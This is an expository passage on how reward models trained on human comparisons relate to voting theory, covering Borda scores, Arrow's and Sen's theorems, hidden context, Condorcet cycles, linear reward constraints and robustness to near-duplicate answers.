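| B and C | C > A > B |
| A and C | A > B > C |

In the last row, A's reward is 0.74 above C's, although nine of the 11 raters would have chosen C. Whoever chooses which pairs to show can therefore determine the winner without changing anyone's opinion.

A milder version of this happens whenever the model that writes the answers produces some more often than others. Halpern and colleagues define an answer's Borda score as the chance that a random rater prefers it to an answer drawn at random from those the model writes. For the 11 raters, this puts C ahead of B only if A makes up more than 3/11 (about 27 percent) of the answers. C beats A by more than B does, so frequent comparisons with A raise C's score relative to B's.

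Near-copies have the same effect. Suppose the model writes A, B, C and a paraphrase of C, and the raters are evenly split between the two versions of C. A's share is now one quarter, so B moves ahead of C, which loses first place because the model wrote it twice. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often write many variations of a few answers, which makes this a practical concern.

One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. It places answers in a space where similar ones are close together, and weights each answer by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. If raters' preferences change gradually across the space, adding a near-copy then has little effect on the rewards. But the developers still have to decide what counts as similar, and that decision influences which answer wins.

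The result also depends on the loss being logistic. Another common choice, the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − lead of the preferred option). For the 11 raters it gives B and C equal rewards, although An and colleagues list it as "Borda-like". Real reward models also cannot set each reward freely, because they calculate all of them from shared parameters. Ge and colleagues show that such a model can violate even unanimity, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) examines when this happens.

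### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is the obvious example, since developers usually pool comparisons without names. The rater's instructions or mood can also be hidden context.

The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. Most users are from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

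Copeland and Kemeny would have the same problem as Borda here, because all three follow the majority when there are only two options. A comparison doesn't record how much better one option is than the other, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Raters choose A half the time in both populations, so a method that uses only comparisons must give the same result for both, and that result will be wrong for at least one of them.

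With three options, training can go against both the majority and the average benefit. In another of their examples, the options have these values:

| Option | Value to raters | Average value | Pairwise votes per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |

A has by far the highest average value, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to each of the others. Training still gives B the highest reward, because B almost always beats C.

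Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it adds independent random noise to each option's value, with the same distribution for every option, then under a mild condition the fitted rewards rank options by average value. This noise assumption describes careless raters fairly well, but not groups with opposing interests.

The researchers also tested a case where the hidden context was the question raters had to answer. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons record which answer is more helpful and others which is less harmful. In the original data, a reward model could predict the question from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness data came from prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite question. They then trained reward models and gave them pairs of answers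 to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Harmful answer gets the higher reward | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without saying which | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A reward model trained on the two kinds of judgement pooled together gave the harmful answer the higher reward in a quarter of cases. The experiment exaggerates the problem, because the relabelling deliberately removed clues that a real reward model could use. It also measured rewards, not the behaviour of a trained chatbot. But it shows that pooling comparisons can weaken a safety preference that is clear in one part of the data.

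Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the model predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer. A wide range suggests that the answer's value depends on information the model doesn't have. In the experiment, a harmful but helpful answer could have a high average reward and still score badly under one of the two questions. When the researchers compared answers by the low end of the range, the best version ranked the harmful answer higher only 13.4 percent of the time, with 66.2 percent accuracy on helpfulness. Using the low end suits safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject an answer. It could work badly for the Pell Grant, because raters disagree both about answers that a minority badly needs and about answers that a minority strongly dislikes, so the two kinds can have similar ranges.

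## Does Arrow's theorem rule out learning one objective?

A reward model gives each answer a number, and numbers always form a ranking. Training a reward model on many people's comparisons therefore turns conflicting preferences into one transitive ranking, the task Arrow's theorem concerns. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) infers from this that no unique voting rule lets developers train AI while treating every rater equally. Adding a theorem by Amartya Sen, he concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

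Arrow's theorem allows a rule to treat raters equally. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all do, and so do the losses that lead to them. Equal treatment doesn't single out one rule because many rules satisfy it. The theorem implies only that each of these rules breaks some other condition.

### Testing the training against each condition

Suppose again that all raters compare every pair of answers and that training can set each answer's reward freely. The Bradley–Terry loss then ranks the answers by Borda score, and it meets all but one of Arrow's conditions:

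| Arrow's condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Handles every profile | Yes | With a small penalty on large rewards, the loss always has a minimum |
| Returns a ranking | Yes | Rewards are numbers |
| Unanimity | Yes | If every rater prefers a to b, a has the higher Borda score |
| No dictator | Yes | Every rater's comparisons count equally |
| IIA | No | Each reward depends on comparisons with all the other answers |

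In the 11-rater profile, for example, moving A to the bottom of every ballot reverses the order of B and C, as it does under the Borda rule.

Changing the loss would not solve the problem. Fitting rewards to majority labels gives Copeland's order and minimising mistakes gives Kemeny's, and both rules break IIA too. By Arrow's theorem, no other loss can give a rule that meets all five conditions, as long as the rewards come from the raters' rankings.

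Meeting the other four conditions does not require much. Mishra points out that a process in which two raters share all the power has no dictator in Arrow's sense, although few people would call it democratic. A company that hired all its raters from one town would pass too.

RLHF optimises continuous rewards, but those rewards still rank the answers, and Arrow's conditions apply to that ranking however large the gaps between rewards are. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues instead that Arrow's formal conditions do not transfer directly, because they concern rankings of discrete options rather than continuous rewards. Numerical scores can provide a way around the theorem if raters give them on a common scale, but here the raters give only comparisons.

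The same paper concludes more broadly that no way of combining conflicting preferences is value-neutral. That is true, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. Even with two answers, where the theorem does not apply, someone has to decide whose comparisons count.

### Two conditions called IIA

The Bradley–Terry model does satisfy a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is not Arrow's. It comes from the work of the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce on individual choice, published in 1959. Luce's condition requires the odds of choosing a over b to stay the same whatever other options are available. The Bradley–Terry model extends naturally to choices from a larger set S:

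P(a chosen from S) = e^(r(a)) / (sum of e^(r(c)) over all options c in S)

The ratio of the probability of a to that of b does not depend on S, because dividing one by the other cancels the sum and leaves e^(r(a) − r(b)). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to generate whole rankings. A simulated rater picks a first choice this way, removes it, picks the next from what remains, and so on.

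| | Arrow's IIA | Luce's IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | A rule that combines raters' rankings | The probabilities of choosing each option |
| What varies | How raters rank the other options | Which other options are available |
| What must not vary | The collective order of a and b | The odds of choosing a over b |
| Bradley–Terry | Training breaks it | The fitted model satisfies it |

The 11 raters illustrate both rows of results. With the fitted rewards held fixed, the odds of C over B are about 1.13 to 1 whether or not A is available, as Luce's condition requires. If the raters move A to the bottom and the developers fit the rewards again, the odds of C over B fall to about 4 to 7. This reverses the collective order of B and C even though no rater changed how they ranked the two, so the training breaks Arrow's condition.

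Using Luce's condition where an argument needs Arrow's leads to false claims. Someone might reason that training satisfies IIA and unanimity and returns a ranking, so by Arrow's theorem it must have a dictator. Someone else might conclude that training is safe from spoilers.

Luce's condition can also describe raters poorly. Suppose raters are evenly split between B and C, and the model also writes a paraphrase of C. If they are also evenly split between the two versions of C, half of them rank B first and a quarter rank each version of C first. Adding the paraphrase has raised the odds that a rater's first choice is B rather than the original C from 1:1 to 2:1. But every pairwise comparison is still tied, so the fitted rewards are all equal. If the starting model writes the three answers equally often, the trained chatbot will give a version of C two thirds of the time.

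### How training differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list four differences between the two settings:

| | Voting theory | Training on human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | A sample from endlessly many prompts and answers |
| Input | Often a full ranking from every voter | Comparisons of a few answers by each rater, from a group that may not represent the population |
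| Output | One winner, or a fixed number of winners | A score for any answer, including unseen ones |
| Test | Axioms, or the utility lost by the choice | Performance on all possible prompts and answers |

They think some of voting theory's conditions, including unanimity and reinforcement, carry over after rewording. Others, such as the requirement that a rule produce no ties, have no clear equivalent. They also consider strategic voting less pressing in training, partly because the output is a scoring function for a very large number of answers. They cite work on a related classification problem in which about 10 percent of raters had to coordinate to change the learned model substantially.

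Their rewording of Condorcet consistency tests whether raters' average reward for a exceeds their average reward for b by some margin. They describe this average as capturing majority preference, but the two can differ. Suppose 60 percent of raters value a 1 point more than b, while 40 percent value b 3 points more than a. A majority prefers a, but b's average reward is 0.6 points higher. Average rewards never form a cycle, so the new condition avoids the Condorcet paradox, but it requires averages that comparisons may not reveal.

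An and Du call Arrow-style impossibilities "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF because of the mismatch between elections and training. They still value these results as a warning that no rule will have every desirable property. Their judgement is fair for the original theorem, which assumes complete rankings from a fixed group, but it leaves open whether a similar theorem holds when developers see only a sample.

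Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves a version of Arrow's theorem for rules that learn from a sample of preferences. In his model there are many issues, each with several possible outcomes, and a rule receives only a random sample of people's rankings on randomly chosen issues. For a chatbot, an issue could be a prompt and the outcomes its possible answers. The rule must return a ranking for every issue, including those missing from the sample. If each issue has at least three outcomes and the rule may return any combination of rankings, it cannot satisfy probabilistic versions of unanimity and IIA together with a convergence condition. Convergence seems to replace Arrow's ban on dictators, since a rule that copied one randomly drawn rater's rankings would never settle on a result as the sample grew.

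A real model cannot produce every combination of rankings, because changing its answers to one prompt also changes its answers to others. Qiu's second theorem covers such restrictions, using stronger versions of IIA and convergence. The impossibility depends on whether the combinations the model can produce have a certain cyclic structure on at least one issue. In Arrow's setting, every issue has this structure. Sampling and limited models therefore don't automatically remove the impossibility, although some restrictions do.

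Qiu's results are more encouraging when every issue has only two outcomes, as in his example of pairwise comparisons between chatbot answers. With a large enough sample, choosing the combination of outcomes that agrees with the most sampled votes comes close to the best possible agreement with the whole population. But if answers A against B, B against C and C against A are three separate issues, the chosen outcomes may form a cycle. Allowing only combinations that fit a ranking turns the method into Kemeny's rule, which again breaks IIA.

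### Sen's paradox and private choices

Mishra's claim that universal alignment is impossible relies on a theorem Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy two requirements for every profile. At least two people must each have the final say over some private choice, and the group must not choose b if everyone prefers a to b.

Stanford's textbook chapter gives the classic example, in which two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of a controversial book:

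| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it > Prude reads it > Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it > Lewd reads it > nobody reads it |

Prude has the final say between reading the book and nobody reading it, so "nobody" beats "Prude reads it". Lewd has the same right, so "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody". But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. These three requirements form a cycle, so every choice violates one of them.

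Mishra's own example, with three statements about a political party, does not produce a conflict. One rater ranks the statements 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. The ranking 2, 3, 1 is consistent with the private choices Mishra describes and with the raters' only shared preference, which is for 3 over 1.

Sen's theorem does raise the issue of private choices, which ordinary reward training ignores. The training pools comparisons and counts everyone's opinion on every pair. With Prude and Lewd as the only raters, "Prude reads it" gets 3 Borda points, "nobody" gets 2 and "Lewd reads it" gets 1, so training would favour making Prude read the book.

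But the theorem applies whether or not an AI learns a single objective. The conflict arises because both people care about what the other reads, and it would remain if each had a separate chatbot. People often have such preferences about AI. For instance, they may not want anyone else to receive instructions for building a bomb. Mishra recommends aligning AI with narrower groups of users, which may help because their members are likely to agree more. However, two people are enough for the paradox, and people in one group can still object to what another group's chatbot does. The theorem shows that some sets of preferences produce a conflict, not that all do, so it doesn't support Mishra's suggestion that every model trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

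### A single reward cannot represent a cycle

Arrow's theorem is about how a rule behaves across different profiles. A more direct limit is that, even for a single profile, a reward may be unable to match every majority preference. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the reward would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

Liu and colleagues prove that if no pair of answers is tied, some reward agrees with every majority exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. When there are no cycles or ties, one such reward is the number of other answers each answer beats. If A beats B, then A also beats everything B beats, so A has more wins.

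This requirement is weak because the reward has to match only the direction of each majority, not its size. Even when such a reward exists, training may not find it. The earlier profile, with three raters for A > B > C and two for B > C > A, has no cycle, so some reward agrees with every majority. But Bradley–Terry training puts B above A, although three of the five raters prefer A.

In a profile without ties, checking groups of three answers is enough to tell whether there are any cycles. Suppose the shortest cycle has four or more answers, and in it A beats B and B beats C. If C beats A, these three form a shorter cycle. If A beats C, leaving out B gives a shorter cycle. Both cases contradict the assumption, so the shortest cycle must have three answers.

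### Why more answers make cycles more likely

With three answers, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6 percent of all possible divisions of the raters among the six rankings produce a cycle. They then prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers n grows, even if the number of raters stays the same. With at least three raters who rank at random,

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

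where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Suppose three raters rank n answers at random, and we divide the answers into separate groups of three. For each group, 12 of the 216 possible profiles are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. The groups are independent, so the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 43 percent with 30 answers and more than 99 percent with 300.

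Purely random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for raters who follow Luce's formula and tend to prefer better answers. Each answer has a weight, and a rater ranks the answers by picking them one at a time, with probability proportional to their weights. All weights must lie between two fixed positive limits, so no answer can become overwhelmingly better or worse than the rest as n grows. The constants now depend on these limits and on the number of raters.

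Liu and colleagues' assumptions don't support their general conclusion that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences fully. In an infinite population that follows Luce's formula, the share who prefer a to b is a's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of each weight as the reward. A single reward therefore represents the whole population perfectly, and the cycles arise only because a small group of raters is a noisy sample.

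Suppose three answers have weights 4, 2 and 1. Three raters produce a cycle about 2.5 percent of the time. With 101 raters the chance is below 0.1 percent, because the majority of a larger group more reliably favours the better answer. Collecting more judgements therefore removes cycles of this kind from any fixed set of answers with different weights. It doesn't remove a cycle caused by real conflict. A population that divides in the same proportions as the 11 raters has a cycle no matter how many members a company asks.

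A cycle also does not always affect which answer is best. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which three form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 percent of the votes. A reward model could still put the fourth answer first. The chance of a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats all the others, also shrinks as answers are added, but more slowly. With three raters and n answers, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves it.

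### How common are cycles in real rankings?

Cycles seem to be uncommon in elections with few candidates. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon". *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) reports that only 18 of 1,079 elections lacked a group of candidates, equal in number to the seats, who each beat everyone outside the group. This measure can miss cycles within the group or among the candidates outside it, so 18 is a minimum for the number of elections with cycles.

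Other kinds of rankings produce more cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* found a Condorcet winner in 86 percent of profiles. In another 8 percent, an option tied at least one comparison but lost none. In the remaining 6 percent, every option lost to another, which is possible only if there is a cycle. That share was 35 percent for city rankings.

AI benchmarks provide another test, with metrics in place of human raters. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied 23 older language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. On formal logic, three metrics produce the smallest possible Condorcet cycle:

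| Metric | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 > Qwen1.5 > GPT-3.5 |
| Time taken | Qwen1.5 > GPT-3.5 > GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 > GPT-4 > Qwen1.5 |

They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but a subject counts if a search over models and metrics turns up even one cycle. In a separate test, they formed 198,702 profiles from sets of three to five models and three to six metrics. Majorities gave a consistent ranking in 93.65 percent of these profiles, compared with the 66.64 percent expected from random rankings.

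The results depended mainly on how much the metrics conflicted. With three measures of accuracy, every profile had a consistent majority ranking. With one measure each of accuracy, time and length, 80.84 percent of profiles did. On another collection, OpenML, majorities gave a consistent ranking on only 40 of 80 datasets, although a single model beat all the others on another 21.

Ranking the models by their average place avoids cycles but breaks IIA. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a list of 15 models on one subject, Claude 3 Opus dropped from above GPT-3.5 to below it. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

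Measures of speed and accuracy may conflict more regularly than human opinions do. Nobody seems to have published how often people's rankings of chatbot answers form cycles. The closest evidence in the earlier sections comes from designers who ranked AI-generated graphics, and their rankings formed cycles no more often than random ones would. Raters usually see only four to nine answers per prompt, so cycles in the collected rankings may be fairly rare. A chatbot can write far more answers than that, which makes cycles among all its possible answers much more likely. But many of these cycles would involve answers so similar that choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

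### Comparisons do not reveal how much people care

A single reward can also go wrong when there is no cycle. In the earlier example of hidden context, people always chose the option that was worth more to them, but two populations that made the same choices still differed in average benefit.

One might hope to infer the strength of people's preferences from inconsistent choices, since someone who cares little will choose almost at random while someone who cares a lot will nearly always choose the same way. Halpern and colleagues explain why this generally fails when developers know only the overall share who prefer each answer. The following example has two groups of 300 people, each of whom chooses between A and B by the Bradley–Terry formula:

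| Group | Value of B minus value of A | Chance of choosing B | Total over 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 for everyone | 55% | +60 |
| Second | 1.45 for 200 people, −3.48 for 100 people | 81% for the 200, 3% for the 100 | −58 |

In the second group, the average chance of choosing B is (2 × 81% + 3%)/3 = 55%, the same as in the first. Bradley–Terry training therefore gives B a reward 0.20 above A's in both cases. That gap matches the average difference in value in the first group, but the second group would be better off in total with A.

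Information about the size of the loss disappears because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone who loses 3.48 from B chooses it 3 percent of the time, and someone who loses twice as much chooses it 0.1 percent of the time. Doubling the loss therefore reduces B's average share of the choices only slightly. If the chance of choosing B rose linearly with its value, we could calculate the average value from the average share.

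More raters would make the 55 percent figure more precise but wouldn't help tell the two groups apart. Recording who made each choice could help. If everyone chose twice, with independent errors, 30 percent of the first group would choose B both times, compared with 44 percent of the second. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that two comparisons per rater can, under certain conditions, identify the whole distribution of preferences. Response times may also partly indicate how strongly people feel.

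All of this assumes that people with equally strong preferences are equally consistent. If some raters are more careless, their choices will look like those of people with weak preferences. Even if the numbers were reliable, we would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Adding people's values gives a tie, but multiplying them favours the first answer, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

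### What Arrow's theorem leaves to choice

A company can learn one reward from many raters despite Arrow's theorem. But unless it gives up unanimity or makes one rater a dictator, it cannot guarantee, for every possible set of rankings, that the order of two answers will depend only on how raters rank those two against each other.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, take the theorem as a reason to weaken IIA. Many rules then remain, and their results can differ completely. They give an example with 23 voters:

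| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 4 | A > C > B |
| 9 | B > C > A |
| 4 | C > A > B |
| 2 | C > B > A |

Borda gives C > B > A. Ranked pairs, which drops the weakest majority in this cycle, gives B > C > A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, gives A > B > C. Each option wins under one of the three rules. The margins are 1, 3 and 7, as in the 11-rater profile, so Kemeny gives the same ranking as ranked pairs and Copeland gives a three-way tie.

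Conitzer and colleagues propose making this choice explicit. Developers would have several raters rank the same answers, combine the rankings with a voting rule chosen in advance, and then train the reward model. An and colleagues also want developers to choose the rule deliberately, but through their choice of loss function. Mishra recommends that companies publish their voting rule in each model's documentation, which is sensible even though his impossibility claims go too far. Companies would also need to publish who the raters are and which answers they compare, because both affect the result.

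Developers can also check whether the conflict arises in their data before deciding how to resolve it. Gordienko and colleagues recommend doing this for benchmarks, and their procedure would work equally well for complete rankings of chatbot answers. If majorities form a consistent ranking, developers use it. If not, they look for an option that beats all the others. If there is none, they report the Smith set and choose from it by a stated priority, such as accuracy.

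## What changes when the reward must score answers nobody compared?

A reward model must score an unlimited number of answers that no rater has compared, so it can't store a separate number for each. It calculates all rewards from the same parameters, so changing a parameter to correct one reward changes many others. Unlike Borda, Copeland and Kemeny, which can return any ranking of the options, a reward model can return only the rankings that its parameters can produce, and it therefore loses guarantees that all three rules have.

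### Rewards calculated from features

Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, which they call *linear social choice*. A pretrained language model turns each answer into a fixed list of numbers, called its *features*. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and training adjusts only the weights.

A linear reward can't produce every ranking. If length is its only feature, it can rank a short, a medium and a long answer only from longest to shortest or from shortest to longest, which are two of the six possible orders. Even if every rater likes the medium answer best, no weight on length ranks it first. With d features, a linear reward can usually produce every ranking of up to d + 1 answers, but chatbots write far more answers than the reward has features.

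Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a fitted reward can put b above a when every rater prefers a to b, even if each rater's ranking can be expressed by a linear reward on the features. Some profile produces this reversal for every convex loss that never falls as the rejected answer's reward rises relative to the preferred one's, unless the loss is already at its minimum when the two rewards are equal. The theorem therefore covers both the Bradley–Terry loss and the hinge loss.

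### How training reverses a unanimous preference

Suppose that answers have two features, detail and warmth. Four raters value an answer at its detail plus twice its warmth. A fifth rater also likes warmth but dislikes detail, and values an answer at its warmth minus three times its detail. They compare every pair of the following answers, always choosing the one they value more:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the four raters | Value to the fifth | Fitted reward |
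|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 20 | 61 | −43 | 1.83 |
| B | 11 | 0 | 11 | −33 | 0.92 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.08 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.00 |

Four of the five raters rank the answers A > B > D > C, and the fifth ranks them D > C > B > A. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all return A > B > D > C. Bradley–Terry training would too if it fitted a separate reward to each answer, because it would then give the same order as Borda. But the best-fitting linear reward adds 0.084 for each point of detail and 0.003 for each point of warmth, so it ranks C above D even though all five raters prefer D.

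To put D above C, the reward would have to give more weight to a point of warmth than to a point of detail. Even with equal weights, the best fit would predict that 61 percent of raters prefer B to C. The actual fit predicts 70 percent, which is closer to the real share of 80 percent. Equal weights would raise the predicted share who prefer D to C only from 48 to 50 percent, because C and D have almost the same features. The loss is therefore lower if training gets this pair wrong and fits the others better.

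The example depends on the fifth rater. Without that rater, multiplying the four raters' weights by ever larger numbers would bring the loss on every pair towards zero, and D would rank above C. When raters disagree, large differences in reward add a lot to the loss, because each one makes somebody's choice look very improbable. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, by Hollender and Kraiczy, compares this to a limited budget, which training spends mostly on pairs whose features differ a lot or on kinds of difference that occur often in the data.

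The example also violates majority consistency. The majorities form the ranking A > B > D > C, and the four raters' weights would produce it, but training returns a different ranking. Ge and colleagues prove that the same losses fail this condition too. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not help, because the shares in each comparison would stay the same.

### A rule that respects unanimity

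Fitting the reward to majority labels instead of individual judgements restores majority consistency in the linear setting, but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee unanimity. Sometimes the majorities form a ranking that no linear reward can produce, so any linear reward must reverse at least one majority. A rule that ignores the size of majorities treats 51 percent of the raters the same as all of them, so it may reverse a preference that every rater shares.

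A natural linear version of Kemeny picks, from the rankings a linear reward can produce, the one with the fewest disagreements with voters. It still satisfies reinforcement for rankings, but Ge and colleagues show that it can violate unanimity. If it is required to respect unanimous preferences, it no longer satisfies reinforcement.

Their own remedy, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, fills the ranking from the top. For first place, it goes through the answers from most majority wins to fewest and picks the first one that some linear reward could rank top while respecting every unanimous preference. It fills each later place in the same way, keeping the places above it fixed. In the example, it returns A > B > D > C.

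This rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. It also ranks an answer first if more than half the raters do, and moving the winner up on a ballot never makes it lose. These guarantees depend on every rater's ranking coming from a linear reward. Any rater's weights then respect all the unanimous preferences, so the rule always has at least one ranking to choose from. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out that without this assumption there may be no such ranking, and the rule then returns nothing.

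The rule must also solve a linear program each time it tests an answer in a given place in the ranking. Ranking four answers takes at most ten programs, but ranking 2,000 can take about two million. The rule doesn't require complete rankings from each rater, but it does require data on which preferences are unanimous and which answer the majority prefers in each pair.

A larger limitation is that these guarantees cover only the answers that raters compared. In the example, a reward of 10 per point of detail and 11 per point of warmth also gives A > B > D > C. But if one of two new answers has three more points of detail and the other has two more points of warmth, all five raters would prefer the warmer one, while this reward scores it 8 points lower.

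### Do larger models or better data help?

A reward that could also use squares and products of the two features would fix the four-answer example, because it could give the four answers any values and training would follow Borda again. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem returns with more answers. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree k, they construct a profile with three raters and k(k + 1) + 2 answers in which training reverses a unanimous preference. A linear reward requires four answers, and a polynomial of degree 10 requires 112. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on the size of the parameters. In each case, the other answers almost completely determine the reward near two similar answers that every rater ranks the same way.

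The paper conjectures that the result extends to transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. All of these are worst-case constructions. Neither this paper nor the one by Ge and colleagues measures how often trained reward models reverse unanimous preferences.

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters even though a large group of raters will rarely agree completely, because the "voters" can instead be a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One answer could then be better than another on all three and still get a lower reward.

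Choosing which answers to compare can partly solve this problem. A linear rater's preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training a linear reward preserves unanimity if these differences point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, provided that at least two raters have different priorities. This guarantee also covers answers nobody compared. In the four-answer example, rescaling the differences to equal length is enough to put D above C. Rescaling may not be enough in general, because the directions can still be unbalanced, and correcting that may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

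Majority consistency can fail even with such ideal data. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable here. If two groups have different priorities, a majority-consistent reward must follow the larger group completely and switch sides when the split moves from 51–49 to 49–51. A compromise between the groups might be better.

### Reversals in real rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear reward reverses real preferences. They used 2,710 small elections from the Habermas Machine, a project in which people ranked AI-written statements about topics under discussion. Each election has five raters and four statements. In each trial, the researchers sampled 500 elections, turned the 2,000 statements into 768 features each with a pretrained sentence encoder, and fitted linear rewards in three ways:

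| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Smallest correction plus a charge for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The lower two rows show the paper's own methods. Both add an individual correction to each statement's linear reward, choosing the smallest corrections that make the total agree with every unanimous preference and, except for some pairs in cycles, every majority. A new answer has no correction, so only the linear part is usable in practice, and the table shows the errors of that part alone. The method in the last row also penalizes the linear part for comparisons it gets wrong.

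The features could therefore express almost all of these preferences, but Bradley–Terry training did not produce suitable weights. Shared weights don't account for all the reversed majorities, because free rewards rank answers as Borda does and can also overrule majorities. However, free rewards fitted to the same comparisons would not have reversed any unanimous preference.

The researchers tested the rewards on the same rankings they used to fit them. Nearly 800 weights can fit many accidental features of 2,000 statements, so the low error rates don't show that the new methods score unseen answers better. The researchers also kept the sentence encoder fixed, whereas developers often train the whole reward model.

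### What copies do to each rule

Near-copies can change the result even with free rewards, as the paraphrase of C did for the 11 raters. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed that adding a copy of a candidate should not change who wins, except that one copy may replace another. Borda fails this test on the 11-rater profile. Assume that half the raters prefer each version of a copied answer, so each version gets 5.5 points from the other:

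| Answer copied | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 13 | C |
| A | 13.5 | 17 | 22 | C |
| B | 14 | 17.5 | 17 | B |
| C | 10 | 19 | 18.5 | B |

If C is copied, B's seven votes against C count twice. Copying B helps B, which gains 5.5 points from the copy while C gains only four.

Copeland and Kemeny are safer against copied answers. If there is a Condorcet winner, copying any answer leaves that winner, or one of its copies, in first place. In a cycle, however, copies can affect both rules. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, Copeland ties all three, but copying one of them puts the answer that beats it in first place. Copying C, for example, gives B an extra win and A an extra loss, so B comes first.

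Kemeny still puts B first after one copy of any answer is added. Its ranking, B > C > A, overrules the majority for A over B, which has a margin of 1. With three copies of A there are four versions, each of which beats B by 1. Keeping B first would now overrule a total margin of 4, while overruling the majority for B over C involves a margin of only 3, so the ranking changes to C > A > B. Kemeny therefore resists copies better here, but enough of them can still change the winner.

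Chatbot answers contain many near-copies because a language model tends to write many versions of a few kinds of answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of versions in the data often depends on sampling and filtering rather than on what people like. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to identify.

### Giving similar answers less weight

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward training is sensitive to copies. In their example, copying the lowest-ranked of three answers changes which one comes first. They proposed the remedy of giving less weight to answers with close neighbours. An answer's weight w is the share of the space of possible answers that is nearer to it, by a chosen measure of similarity, than to any other answer in the data. The loss for each comparison is then multiplied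 by the weights of both answers, so the fitted rewards rank answers by

weighted win rate(a) = sum over all answers b of w(b) × (share of raters who prefer a to b)

Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the answers are at three of its corners: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) changes the weights of the first two only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy gets 0.395 and the original falls to 0.025, so together they weigh 0.42, close to the original's weight of 0.375 before the near-copy was added.

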